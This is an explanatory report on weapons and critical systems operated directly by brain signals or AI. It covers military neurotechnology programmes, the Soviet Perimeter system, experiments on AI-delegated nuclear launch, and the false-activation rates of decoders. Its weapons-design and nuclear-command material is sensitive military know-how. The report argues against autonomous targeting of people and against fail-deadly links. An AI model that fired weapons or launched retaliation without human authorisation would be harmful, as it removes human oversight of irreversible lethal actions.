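# Weapons and critical systems under the direct control of a brain or an AI: risks and safeguards

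## Direct control links and what exists today

A direct control link lets a person or an AI operate a weapon or another critical system with few or no separate steps between decision and effect. For example, a soldier's brain activity might steer a vehicle, or an AI system's output might go straight to a gun. Weapons are the main case, but power grids and the chain through which a state orders the release of nuclear weapons raise the same problem, because a wrong command there can also do irreversible harm.

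Armed forces have studied links to the brain since the late twentieth century. In *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, an overview for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) attribute the present interest to the pace of modern battlefields. Sensors and uncrewed systems produce ever more data, decisions have to be made faster, and some writers now call the human the least efficient part of the system. Militaries can respond by connecting people more closely to machines or by letting machines make the decisions. The second approach is much further along. Some ship-defence guns already fire by themselves, whereas brain control of weapons exists in laboratories, plans and thought experiments.

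### From decision to effect in four steps

A control link is the path from a controller's decision to a physical effect, and it can include four steps. The *signal* is the physical trace that the decision leaves, such as the pressure of a finger, a voltage at an electrode, or a line of output from a model. *Interpretation* turns that trace into a command, such as "fire" or "turn left". *Authorisation* determines whether this command, from this controller, may take effect now. *Execution* is what the machine then does.

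A rifle is a good baseline. The signal is the pull of a finger, and it needs almost no interpretation because a trigger has only one meaning. The safety catch provides crude authorisation, and the shooter's orders and training provide the rest. A remote control keeps all four steps but carries them out over a distance. The button press becomes a radio message, which the receiver decodes by a fixed code and can reject if it arrives garbled. A designer can also require an arming switch or a second person's approval. The operator is less certain, however, that the message will arrive, or arrive on time.

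The hard part of using a brain–computer interface is interpreting the user's brain activity. No fixed code ties a pattern of activity to "fire", so software has to estimate from a noisy recording which command the person most likely meant, and the estimate can be wrong even when every component works as designed. Someone holding a rifle can also imagine pulling the trigger while keeping their finger still. An interface that responds to imagined movement bypasses the muscles and removes this natural barrier, so imagining the shot can fire the weapon unless the designer adds another safeguard.

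An AI controller's output needs almost no interpretation, because a model can issue machine commands directly. The uncertainty is instead about whether the model has classified the scene correctly and whether it acts as its makers intended. There is an authorisation step only where someone has built one outside the model.

| Link | Signal | Interpretation | Authorisation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
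| Rifle trigger | Pull of a finger | Almost none | Safety catch and the shooter's restraint | At the shooter's hand |
| Remote control | Button press, sent by radio | Fixed code | Separate step, easy to add to | At a distance, after a delay |
| Brain–computer interface, deliberate command | Brain activity from an imagined movement | Statistical estimate | Merges with interpretation unless a designer separates them | Usually at a distance |
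| Brain–computer interface, automatic reaction | Brain's response to an image | Statistical estimate | Merges with interpretation, and the deliberate decision disappears too | Usually at a distance |
| AI controller | Model output | Almost none | Absent unless it sits outside the model | On board or at a distance |

A system is *tightly coupled* when its steps follow one another so fast or so rigidly that nobody can catch an error in between. The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. A human *in the loop* must approve each action, a human *on the loop* can only intervene to stop it, and a human *out of the loop* has no part in it. These terms describe a person's authority over an action, but someone with that authority may lack the time or information to use it. An on-the-loop supervisor of a tightly coupled link may lack both.

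### How a brain–computer interface works

A brain–computer interface records activity in the nervous system and translates it into commands for a machine. *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development* (2021), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), divides such a system into a component that records the neural signal, one that processes it into features for a computer to classify, and an application that performs the task. These correspond to signal, interpretation and execution. None of them covers authorisation, which matters far more for a gun than for a cursor or a prosthetic hand.

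The same article calls the recording component perhaps the weakest link, and the drawbacks of the available sensors explain why. Surgeons can insert electrodes into the brain tissue, which gives the most precise recording, or lay them on the brain's surface. A less invasive method brings electrodes close to the brain on a stent or catheter, without open surgery. Implants carry medical risk, and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, adds that the immune system may attack the sensor and degrade it over time. The usual alternative is electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG needs no surgery, but skin and skull weaken and scatter the signal. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also works from outside the head, by tracking blood oxygen. Blood flow changes slowly, and the scanners are expensive and hard to move, so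 fMRI is poorly suited to controlling anything in the field.

Muscle sensors, such as the wristband Meta sells with its augmented-reality glasses, detect the electrical activity of muscles. Unlike brain sensors, they register a command only after the nervous system has sent it to the body. This difference is useful for a weapon because the user must at least begin a movement, which preserves part of the barrier between thinking and doing.

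Every type of sensor needs a decoder to interpret its recordings, and the decoder usually has to be fitted to one person. In a typical calibration, the user repeatedly imagines squeezing a hand on cue, then rests on cue, and the software fits a model that distinguishes the two sets of recordings. The user may have to repeat the exercise because electrodes shift and brain signals drift. In operation, the decoder computes a score several times a second or faster for how closely the latest stretch of signal matches "squeeze", and it issues the command when the score passes a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and lowering it catches more of the commands the user intends but also lets through more unintended ones.

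Medical trials show what direct brain control can achieve under favourable conditions. PsyPost's *Unprecedented brain implant allows paralyzed man to completely control his computer* describes a system from the University of California, Davis, that lets a paralysed man move a mouse pointer by thinking of moving his hand, and click by thinking of squeezing it. He uses it at home without researchers present. Results from sensors outside the skull are more modest. Carnegie Mellon University's *Refined AI approach improves noninvasive BCI performance* reports an experiment in which 28 people tracked a randomly moving target on a screen by thought alone, in 60-second trials. Both were experiments with willing users in calm surroundings, and the implant evidence comes from very few people. Johns Hopkins APL's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface* put the number of people with such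 an implant at about 50 in 2024.

Interfaces also differ in the direction signals travel. One-way devices either receive signals from the brain or send signals to it, and two-way devices do both. A pilot with a two-way device could in principle steer a drone and feel a warning from it over the same connection.

For weapons, the most important distinction is between active and reactive interfaces, which Koecke (2025) draws in *Merging man and machine*, a legal analysis of brain-controlled weapons. An *active interface* responds to a command that the user forms deliberately, such as an imagined button press. A *reactive interface* responds to the brain's automatic reaction to something seen or heard, which begins before the person is aware of it. The usual way to produce this reaction is to show someone a new image every 200 to 500 milliseconds and ask them to spot a particular kind of object.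 Recognizing the object leaves a trace in brain activity that the interface can treat as a command.

### The example vehicle

Koecke works through both kinds with an imagined weapon, an uncrewed ground vehicle with a machine gun and a 360-degree camera, and based its design partly on feasibility studies. A slightly extended version of this vehicle makes a useful test case.

In the first version, a soldier commands the vehicle from a distance by brain signals. With an active interface, the soldier looks around through the camera, identifies a lawful target and imagines pressing a button with the right hand. The computer matches the brain signal to that imagined press, and in Koecke's set-up the match itself authorises the vehicle to strike. The soldier still decides to shoot, but no later step checks whether the computer decoded the signal correctly.

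With a reactive interface, the soldier watches a stream of images of the vehicle's surroundings. The brain responds about 250 to 500 milliseconds after a target appears, and that response fires the gun. The soldier can disconnect at any point but does not decide on each shot. Koecke compares the soldier's brain to a mechanical part of the weapon. It serves as the button in the active set-up, and as both the button and the processor in the reactive one. At one image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, the soldier sees between 7,200 and 18,000 images an hour, and the interface either fires or holds fire on each one.

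The second version replaces the soldier with an AI. The vehicle, camera and gun stay the same, but a model receives the images, picks out targets and sends the command to fire. Depending on how the designer sets up authorisation, a human may approve each shot, watch and have a button to stop the system, or not be involved.

The calculations about the vehicle use an assumed rate of one output per second, either "fire" or "hold", for both the decoder in the active set-up and the model in the AI version. That makes 3,600 outputs an hour for each. The rate keeps the arithmetic easy, and a real system could well run faster.

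Mantellassi and Madziwa point out that AI has improved the deciphering of brain signals and their translation into outputs. So the brain-controlled vehicle, like the AI-controlled one, probably uses a trained model, which interprets the brain signals to estimate what the soldier meant.

### What militaries have built so far

The best-documented programme for healthy soldiers is DARPA's Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, or N3. DARPA (2018) described it as a portable system for able-bodied people that would read from and write to several points in the brain at once, without surgery. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) named the teams: Battelle, Carnegie Mellon University, Johns Hopkins APL, the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), Rice University and Teledyne Scientific. The agency's programme page, *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*,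 still lists the technical target of 16 independent channels in 16 cubic millimetres of tissue, reading and writing within 50 milliseconds. The intended uses include controlling unmanned aircraft and cyber-defence systems. DARPA wanted the system in four years, which Krishnan Thyagarajan of PARC, who led one of the projects, called "an aggressive timeline" in IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*.

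DARPA now lists N3 as complete but gives no results with that notice. One team, at Johns Hopkins APL, has made its findings public. It reported that neural tissue deforms by a few tens of nanometres when neurons fire, and that a laser and a special camera can detect the movement. David Blodgett, who led the team, says a non-invasive device faces two challenges: finding a usable signal and recording it through the scalp and skull. The team's result concerns finding the signal.

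Evidence that N3 reached human tests is weaker. Geo News' *Pentagon's 'mind control' program EXPOSED* quotes a last update, from 2023, saying that one unnamed team had begun testing on people. The article wrongly calls N3 a secret programme, so its account should be treated with caution. The date does fit the plan, though, which had three phases of 12, 18 and 18 months, or four years in total, starting from the awards of May 2019.

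Since then DARPA has moved on to a programme called Firefox, for which it met prospective bidders in September 2026. In its invitation, *Proposer Day* (2026), DARPA claims that a non-invasive optical system can record neural signals at cortical depth in humans. The fuller notice, *Firefox Proposers Day* (2026), says the system uses a fibre on the scalp to detect the activity of a small population of neurons. If the claim holds up, it is progress on Blodgett's second challenge, but the system is still a long way from a control device. DARPA acknowledges that current experimental models have a single sensor channel, whereas N3 aimed for sixteen, and that they produce data faster than conventional digital computers can handle. Firefox is due to last 36 months, so it cannot finish before late 2029, and DARPA expects its contractors to produce components and prototypes for a future interface.

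Israel has been more open about the military purpose. On 10 February 2026 Alona Barnea, who directs the Neurotechnology Division in the Defence Ministry's research directorate, spoke about the work at a conference in Tel Aviv. The Jerusalem Post reported a programme to let a single operator control several uncrewed systems "via neural signals alone". Her remarks in Calcalist's *Israeli defense official* are more cautious. She said researchers are working on using the brain to communicate with drones, and studying how drone operators could use brain interfaces and how one person could manage a swarm. The concrete tools she mentioned were eye movements and muscle signals.

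In the Ynetnews interview *Flying drones with your eyes*, Barnea argues that a commander should not have to let go of a weapon to direct a drone overhead. The soldier's hands would still control the gun, while the brain signal would go to the drone. She thinks the brain can easily learn to give simple commands such as left, right or forward, because imagining a hand movement activates the same neurons as making it. She also expects many failures. She says that former science fiction is "already in advanced trials", but that remark isn't specifically about brain-controlled drones. Her principle is "AI executes. Humans decide." But with so few commands available, the drone's software would have to work out most of each manoeuvre, and nearly all of it in a swarm, so the software would also make many of the decisions.

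Writing for UNIDIR in 2025, Mantellassi and Madziwa judged that military neurotechnology is "still in its very early stages", behind its civilian counterpart and largely confined to laboratories in a few countries. They say progress is held back because components are limited, the body degrades devices and signals, and scientists still don't fully understand the brain. Yet they also rank the remote operation of uncrewed vehicles among the most probable military uses of brain–computer interfaces. They repeat a forecast from a 2021 handbook chapter by Łukasz Kamieński that such interfaces will be used to operate swarms in the near future, but nothing in the DARPA or Israeli record yet supports that forecast.

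Koecke also cites reports of research in China, Russia and France, and a US patent on remote weapon control. Some current military work is aimed at monitoring rather than control. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a $1.2 million project in which the US Air Force and the start-up Neurable are studying whether headphones with electrodes can track service members' cognitive fitness.

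No fielded weapon is publicly known to fire in response to a brain signal. Modern Diplomacy's *Pentagon's Alleged "Mind Control" Program*, an opinion piece disputing the more excited coverage of N3, finds no proof that soldiers can control weapons this way on the battlefield. Secret work could exist, and the public record does lag. For example, the existence of Barnea's department was classified until a few weeks before her interview. But a secret weapon of this kind would need a far better sensor and decoder than the open programmes have shown.

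AI, by contrast, is already used between sensor and weapon. Much of it works before the signal step, in tools that sort sensor data, build a picture of the battlefield and support decisions. Mantellassi and Madziwa see growing incentives to let such tools coordinate uncrewed systems and assist in command. A person then gives the order, based on what the software has selected. Some attack drones in Ukraine use software at a later step. The pilot chooses a target, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. Full automation is older than either use. The Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since the 1980s, can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile without approval for each shot once its crew has switched it to automatic. It uses preset criteria to identify fast objects heading for the ship, whereas the AI version of the example vehicle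 would have to distinguish fighters from civilians.

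## Deciding whether a direct link is needed

Advocates claim that a direct link would cut reaction time, let one operator run many machines, leave a soldier's hands and eyes free, keep a weapon working when communications fail, and make threats credible. Militaries do need these things, but a direct link should be compared with the best ordinary control that the same effort could produce, such as a better screen, a faster radio or a well-placed switch. By that standard, several of the claims are arguments for more autonomy or for remote control.

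### Speed

Missile defence is the clearest case for a direct link. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds. In that time a crew member would have to notice it, recognise it, aim and fire, and perhaps do the same for a second missile. This is impractical with ordinary controls, so navies have accepted automatic guns like the Phalanx for decades. The crew still decides when to leave the gun on automatic.

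Missile defence is also easier to automate because an incoming missile carries nobody and radar can measure its speed and course directly. A wrong shot usually only wastes ammunition, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against both missiles and aircraft, shot down one British and one American plane, killing three aircrew. The safety of automatic defence therefore depends on how well friendly aircraft are kept away from it.

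Attacks on people have almost none of these features. Radar cannot distinguish a fighter from a civilian. Koecke cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey's example of a man without a uniform who fires a rifle near a platoon. The soldiers could take him for an attacker when he has just killed a wolf that took one of his goats. Watching for a few more seconds might show them what he was doing, but a faster link removes that time.

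A brain link wouldn't save much time. Koecke concedes that an active interface speeds up an attack only to some extent, because the soldier still has to decide to shoot. The interface removes the finger movement, which takes perhaps a tenth of a second, but the decoder needs some of that time to collect enough signal to identify the command. A reactive interface saves more because it skips the decision. The brain's response takes up to half a second, whereas pressing a button might take half a second to a second. The difference is a few tenths of a second, in which a running person covers about two metres.

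Koecke also claims that the brain reacts to a target much faster than any computer could. That is wrong for current software, which can classify the objects in a video frame within a few hundredths of a second. Both the software and a soldier watching a rapid stream of images may misclassify objects. If speed is the only aim, the AI version of the example vehicle is better than both brain-controlled versions. In an openly speculative paper, *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare*, the computational neuroscientist Jolivet (2025) similarly expects the need for speed to push people out of the direct control of small attack drones.

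### Whether speed forces adoption

Koecke rejects the speed of combat as a defence of reactive interfaces. Some writers argue that once one side fights at machine pace, an army that waits for human decisions will lose, so the law should give more weight to military necessity and less to humanity. Koecke answers with two points. First, a faster pace affects both sides, so it puts neither at a relative disadvantage, and if reactive interfaces are unlawful, the adversary is not allowed to use them either. Second, armies set the pace of combat through the weapons they choose, so a party that has sped up the fighting with reactive interfaces can't cite that speed as its reason for using them.

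Both replies assume that the enemy obeys the ban. If the enemy cheats, the law-abiding army is at a relative disadvantage and has to react to the enemy's pace. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because the same headset and vehicle could run either an active or a reactive decoder, and an inspector couldn't tell which from the hardware. Legally, one side's violation doesn't release the other from its duty to protect civilians, so Koecke's conclusion can stand, though it won't reassure a commander who is losing.

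Koecke says that a ban on weapons under direct brain control would hold both sides to the speed of conscious human decisions or computer-based ones. But the ban would not cover AI weapons, so even if everyone complied, the pace of fighting could keep rising to whatever those weapons can manage. Slowing the fighting would require limits on both technologies.

Still, an enemy's cheating justifies a faster link only where the extra speed would prevent a loss, and a few tenths of a second rarely will. An army under fast attack can shoot down incoming drones automatically, as in missile defence, and can also disperse, take cover or jam the attacker's signals. It can do all this without selecting human targets at the same pace. Anyone asked to match an adversary's speed should first time a whole engagement, from detection to hit, to see which delays the link would remove. If most of the delay comes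 from waiting for an image or for clearance from headquarters, a quicker trigger will make little difference.

### Workload, hands and eyes

Controlling many machines requires more attention than manual work. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each decision takes nine seconds of looking and judging and one second of pressing buttons. Making one decision for each drone then takes 200 seconds. A brain link that halves the button time cuts this to 190 seconds, while software that reduces the looking and judging to four seconds cuts it to 100. The software may do this by making some of the judgments itself.

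The most plausible use for a brain link here is the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that supports a crewed fighter. Jolivet explains that one crew member flies these drones together with an AI. Australia is investigating the idea with Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, and researchers are exploring brain interfaces for the role. A fighter crew's hands are busy, but brain interfaces offer so few commands that the crew member could do little more than choose among the AI's options.

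Barnea's case for keeping a commander's hands free is stronger, at least for steering, since voice commands may fail in noise or give away a position. But an eye tracker, a wristband or a switch on the rifle grip would also work, and would require far less interpretation than brain signals. A direct link is easier to justify for someone who can't move their hands, which is why the medical trials make sense.

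Freeing the operator's eyes is harder, because the operator still has to see what the drone sees. A device that sent the picture straight to the brain would solve this, but Jolivet, who is otherwise optimistic, calls writing information to the brain a distant prospect. Present methods of brain stimulation affect millions or even billions of cells at once, and nobody knows the code that neurons use to communicate. A reactive interface ties up the eyes even more, since the operator has to keep watching the stream of images.

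Jolivet's own case for brain links concerns robots on the ground, preferably humanoid ones. He gives four reasons:

- A person can make better decisions than an AI in a ruined city full of fighters and civilians, and may keep a cooler head at a distance.
- An AI trained in a simulator often performs badly in the real world, while a human operator already understands how the world works.
- Advanced AI uses a lot of energy. If a remote brain does the thinking, the robot can save its power for movement.
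- A brain interface could make operators feel that they are physically present, which dangerous infantry missions may require.

Only the point about presence supports using a brain interface. The others support using a remote human operator, who could instead wear goggles and a suit that makes the robot copy their movements. The energy argument doesn't require a human, because a robot that can send pictures to a distant operator can also send them to a distant computer. For the example vehicle, which only has to drive, aim and shoot, ordinary remote control already provides most of what Jolivet wants.

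### When communications fail

A brain link doesn't prevent jamming, because it only replaces the joystick and the command still has to travel by radio from the soldier to the vehicle. An onboard AI does help, because it needs no incoming command. The Ukrainian drones that steer themselves over the last stretch of their flight are a limited form of this.

Jolivet describes a competing solution, a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone. Radio jamming doesn't affect it, but it leaves very long cables across the battlefield. The operator can still call off an attack over the cable, but with on-board software loses that ability for a few seconds or, if the weapon may search for new targets, for the rest of the mission. A cable is therefore the better choice where it is practical. Where it isn't, the designer can still limit the software to a target that a person has picked.

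The designer must also decide whether the system stops (*fail-safe*) or attacks (*fail-deadly*) when the connection drops. If the example vehicle is fail-safe, it holds its fire and perhaps drives home, and the worst result is usually a lost vehicle. If it is fail-deadly, anyone with a jammer can set off the gun. A fail-deadly design would be absurd in a ground vehicle, but nuclear strategists have taken the idea seriously because they want a threat to remain in force even after the people who made it are dead.

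### Threats that carry themselves out

A threat to retaliate deters an enemy who expects someone to carry it out. An enemy might hope to escape retaliation if it could kill the leadership in the first minutes of a war or cut it off from its forces. Even leaders who survived might see no point in retaliating if that meant their own country's destruction. A fail-deadly link removes both doubts because it retaliates without anyone having to make a fresh decision.

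The American strategist Herman Kahn took this to its limit in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagined a doomsday machine, a buried device able to destroy all human life, linked to a computer with sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Kahn thought the machine would deter extremely well, but he rejected it because a single failure would kill too many people, too automatically.

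The Soviet Union developed a less extreme system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, someone first had to turn the system on. It then checked for evidence that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and, if there was any, for a working line to the General Staff. If the line was open and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that people who could order a counterattack were still alive. If the line was dead, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. Special rockets could then fly over the missile fields and transmit the launch order.

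Specialists disagree about whether that last human step existed. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were killed. He connected it with two long-range missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, that US intelligence had tracked on 13 November 1984. Blair had been a missile launch officer, but The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his theory unlikely, though by no means impossible.

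Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile engineer, had given a different account a month earlier, in an interview summarized in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He said he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors, to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. His institute's director and a senior party official approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev, the military chief, then turned it down on a general's advice, and the trigger "was never realized". This is one man's testimony, written up from the interviewer's notes. Still, both accounts would make sense if engineers designed a fully automatic system and the military kept the rockets but left the launch to people.

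The purpose is unclear as well. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire says that Russia automated because it didn't trust its own people to use the weapons. Two Russians quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* say the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who is sure of being able to retaliate can wait out an uncertain warning. Surikov's interview gives this some support, since he said that well-informed Soviet leaders favoured striking first because they doubted their forces could survive an attack and respond. The system's secrecy also fits this explanation, because a retaliatory system can reassure its owner even if the enemy doesn't know about it and so isn't deterred. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a line about such secrecy in the film *Dr.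 Strangelove*.

### The false death signal

Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash* contains a personal version of the same idea, in which a character carries a nuclear bomb that is wired to his brain and will explode if he dies. A more general thought experiment is a weapon connected to a monitor and set to fire when its owner's heart or brain activity stops. Anyone planning to kill the owner would have to take into account that the weapon would fire.

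The problem is that losing the signal triggers the attack. A broken wire, flat battery or loose electrode would stop a weapon on an ordinary link from firing, but here it looks like the owner's death and launches the attack. Deep anaesthesia can also cause a false reading of death, since it can flatten the brain's electrical activity in a living person.

Suppose the monitor checks for life once a second and wrongly reports death once in a billion checks. It makes about 31.5 million checks a year, so the chance of a false signal is about 3% in one year and 27% over ten. If an enemy also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the owner each year, about 97 of every 100 signals from these two causes would be false.

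Even a perfect monitor wouldn't fix the design, because it could detect that a heart had stopped but not why. A man of sixty has roughly a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying in a given year, mostly from illness, which is ten times the assumed risk of assassination. Firing on a false signal is also much worse than failing to fire after a real killing. The threat has already failed to deter the killer by then, whereas a false signal makes the weapon start the violence it was supposed to prevent.

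Perimeter's extra conditions reduce this risk, but less than they appear to. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, caused by an accident or by terrorists, could set off the sensors and cut the line to the General Staff at the same time. The people in the bunker would then be the only remaining safeguard. RAND, an American research institute, lists a false attack signal from Perimeter as one of three main pathways to an inadvertent nuclear conflict, along with a false alarm from early-warning systems and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia.

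### Do automated threats work better?

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the deterrence argument with survey experiments. They compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might have the same effect.

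The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, people decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack, and Western intelligence agencies confirm that the system is switched on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they supported attacking anyway.

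| Sample | Expected nuclear use, automated against human-controlled threat | Support for defying the threat | Expected risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the UK public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the UK public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
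| 117 UK Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No difference, about 39% for both | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The second public survey was a harder test because it didn't explicitly state that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The MPs also read this softer wording, and each saw both versions of the threat.

Strangely, automation made the MPs more willing to back down without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less certain of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. Both are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. In the first public sample, between 42% and 47% still supported defying Russia, so automation is far from enough to settle a crisis.

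The larger weakness is that participants were told the system was real, which would be hard to establish in an actual crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, admit that states are unlikely to share the code that would prove their claims and have a reason to bluff. They call the effects "meaningful but modest". The surveys also cover only one country and one imagined crisis, and people may not act in a war as they say they would in a questionnaire.

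Even if the findings are correct, they are a weak argument for automated launch. Russia is the aggressor in the scenario, so the experiments measured how useful automation is for blackmail. A defender has safer ways to make retaliation credible. Britain, for example, gives its submarine commanders sealed letters with instructions in case the government is destroyed. McGuire says that the United States has planned extensively for an attack on its leadership, and that removing human decisions would add "substantial risk for minimal benefit".

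That judgement depends partly on submarines staying hidden. McGuire doubts they will remain undetected over the next five to ten years, because AI can pick out increasingly faint signals. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official in the same discussion, doesn't think this is close. If McGuire is right, the pressure to automate retaliation will grow, but a false signal would be just as catastrophic.

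### A decision rule

The choice depends on how much time there is, whether anyone can undo a mistake, and what the target is.

| Time to act | Result of a mistake | Target | Is a direct link justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds or less | Operators can reverse it | Own equipment, such as a faulty power line | Yes. An automatic switch can cut the line, and staff can reconnect it. |
| Seconds | Usually wasted ammunition | Incoming missile or uncrewed drone | Yes, with supervision and friendly aircraft kept clear. |
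| Seconds, after the radio fails | Death | A target that a person has already chosen | Possibly, for the last stretch only and with no search for a replacement. |
| Seconds | Death | People selected by the system | No. Automate the defence against their weapons instead. |
| Minutes or more | Death or lasting damage | Any | No. Ordinary controls are fast enough. |
| Any, after leaders fall silent | Mass death | Another country | No. The link can't reliably tell an attack from a fault. |

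If a direct link is needed because time is short, it should be automatic, since a brain signal is too slow to help. A brain link is justified only if the user's hands are unavailable, simpler sensors are inadequate, and the user can correct a wrong command before it does harm. Steering the example vehicle across open ground by brain signal could meet those conditions, but firing its gun could not.

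## Measuring how often a brain signal is misread as a command

Anyone judging a brain link, even one that only steers, needs to know how often it causes an *unintended activation*, in which the machine carries out a command the user didn't mean to give. The decoder can also miss a real command or mistake "left" for "right". Published tests often combine all these errors in one accuracy figure, although for a gun an unintended activation is usually far worse than a missed command.

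### Recognising that the user wants nothing

The brain is always active, unlike a rifle trigger, which produces no signal when nobody touches it. *Classifying motion states from neural activity of non-human primates for brain-computer interfaces* (2026), a study of monkeys, explains that implanted electrodes keep recording neural activity when there is no intention to move, and that the decoder turns this activity into unwanted output, such as a cursor that jumps about. A decoder whose only possible outputs are "left", "right" and "fire" will produce one of them even when the user intends none, because one always fits the signal slightly better than the others.

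The usual remedy is to add a class for rest. The software can treat rest as another option alongside the commands, or a separate first stage can decide whether the user is giving a command.

*Real-world evaluation of deep learning decoders for motor imagery EEG-based BCIs* (2025) describes a test in which participants imagined a left or a right movement on instruction, 15 times each, and the software chose between left, right and neutral. The experimenter recorded a miss if the software had not recognised the movement after ten seconds, and a false alarm if an arrow appeared on the screen while the participant was idle. The threshold for each command was 40%. With three options, an even split would give each one 33%, so the software could issue a command on evidence only a little better than a guess. That is acceptable for an arrow on a screen, but a weapon would need a much higher threshold.

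### Why accuracy is the wrong number

In many tests, accuracy is the share of prompted trials in which the decoder picked the right command. Every trial contains a command, so this figure doesn't measure how often the decoder detects a command during the hours when the user gives none.

Including rest in the test doesn't solve the problem, because the accuracy score then depends on how much rest there was. Suppose a decoder makes one judgement a second for eight hours, during which the user gives five commands. A useless decoder that always answers "hold" would be right in 28,795 of 28,800 judgements, or 99.98%. A decoder that catches nearly all the commands but raises a false alarm in one of every thousand idle judgements would score lower, at 99.9%, and would issue about 29 commands that the user didn't give.

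A useful report gives both the share of real commands that the decoder detects and the number of unintended activations per hour of idle time, because changing the decoder's threshold improves one and worsens the other.

### An eight-hour watch

Suppose the soldier uses the example vehicle's active interface, in which an imagined button press fires the gun, during an eight-hour watch. The decoder classifies the soldier's brain activity once a second and misclassifies idle activity as "fire" 0.1% of the time. The soldier means to fire five times, and the decoder detects 95% of real commands. These numbers are hypothetical.

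The decoder then issues 28,800 × 0.001 = 28.8 unintended commands and 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 genuine ones, so about 14% of its commands (4.75 out of 33.55) are genuine. Most are unintended despite the low error rate because the decoder has thousands of times more chances to issue an unintended command than a genuine one.

The same decoder would work quite well for steering. If the soldier gave 2,000 steering commands during the watch, the decoder would carry out about 1,900 of them and add about 27 unintended ones, so nearly 99% of the commands it carried out would be genuine. Good performance at steering therefore doesn't show that a decoder is fit to fire a weapon.

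One remedy is to require two detections in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of two false detections is 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million, which leaves about 0.03 unintended commands per watch. But if a second error follows the first 10% of the time, there are about 2.9 unintended commands per watch. The table compares these cases with a decoder that requires only one detection but has a stricter threshold. The calculations treat successive detections of a real command as independent and, for the stricter threshold, treat the scores as following normal (bell-shaped) distributions of equal width.

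| Rule for firing | Unintended commands per watch | Genuine commands carried out, of 5 | Share of commands that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | 28.8 | 4.75 | 14% |
| Two detections, independent errors | 0.03 | 4.5 | 99% |
| Two detections, a second error follows 10% of the time | 2.9 | 4.5 | 61% |
| One detection, threshold raised to one false alarm in a million | 0.03 | 2.5 | 99% |

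Requiring two independent detections is as safe as using the stricter threshold and loses far fewer real commands, but it is hard to make the detections independent. The decoder in *Real-world evaluation of deep learning decoders* uses two seconds of signal for each classification. If the vehicle's decoder did the same and classified the signal every second, two successive classifications would share half their data. A clenched jaw or a vivid thought may also last several seconds and cause two false detections in a row. A second check works better if it fails for different reasons than the decoder, as a physical interlock does.

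Even a rate of 0.03 unintended commands per watch means one unintended command about every 35 watches. An army with 100 such vehicles, each on one watch a day, would have roughly three unintended commands a day.

### Thoughts that resemble commands

A rest class covers only the kinds of rest that someone has recorded. During calibration the user may sit still and look at a cross on a screen, but a soldier on watch listens to the radio, reads, remembers, plans and moves about.

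*Don't put words in my mouth* (Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues, 2025) examined how a speech decoder responds when its user is listening to speech. Five epilepsy patients with electrode grids on the surface of the brain spoke or mimed the syllables "do, re, mi, fa, so, la, ti", and in a separate task watched and heard a woman say them. The team trained a decoder on the speaking task, including its rest periods, and then ran it on the recordings from the listening task. The patients were not speaking during that task, so every syllable the decoder detected was a false positive.

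Decoders that were highly reliable for produced speech could still respond when the person was only listening, even though, on average, only about 11% of the electrodes active when people spoke aloud were also active when they listened. A classifier trained to recognize listening as a separate state could distinguish it from speaking and rest with high accuracy. Designers can therefore remove this cause of false activations if they account for it before the device is in use.

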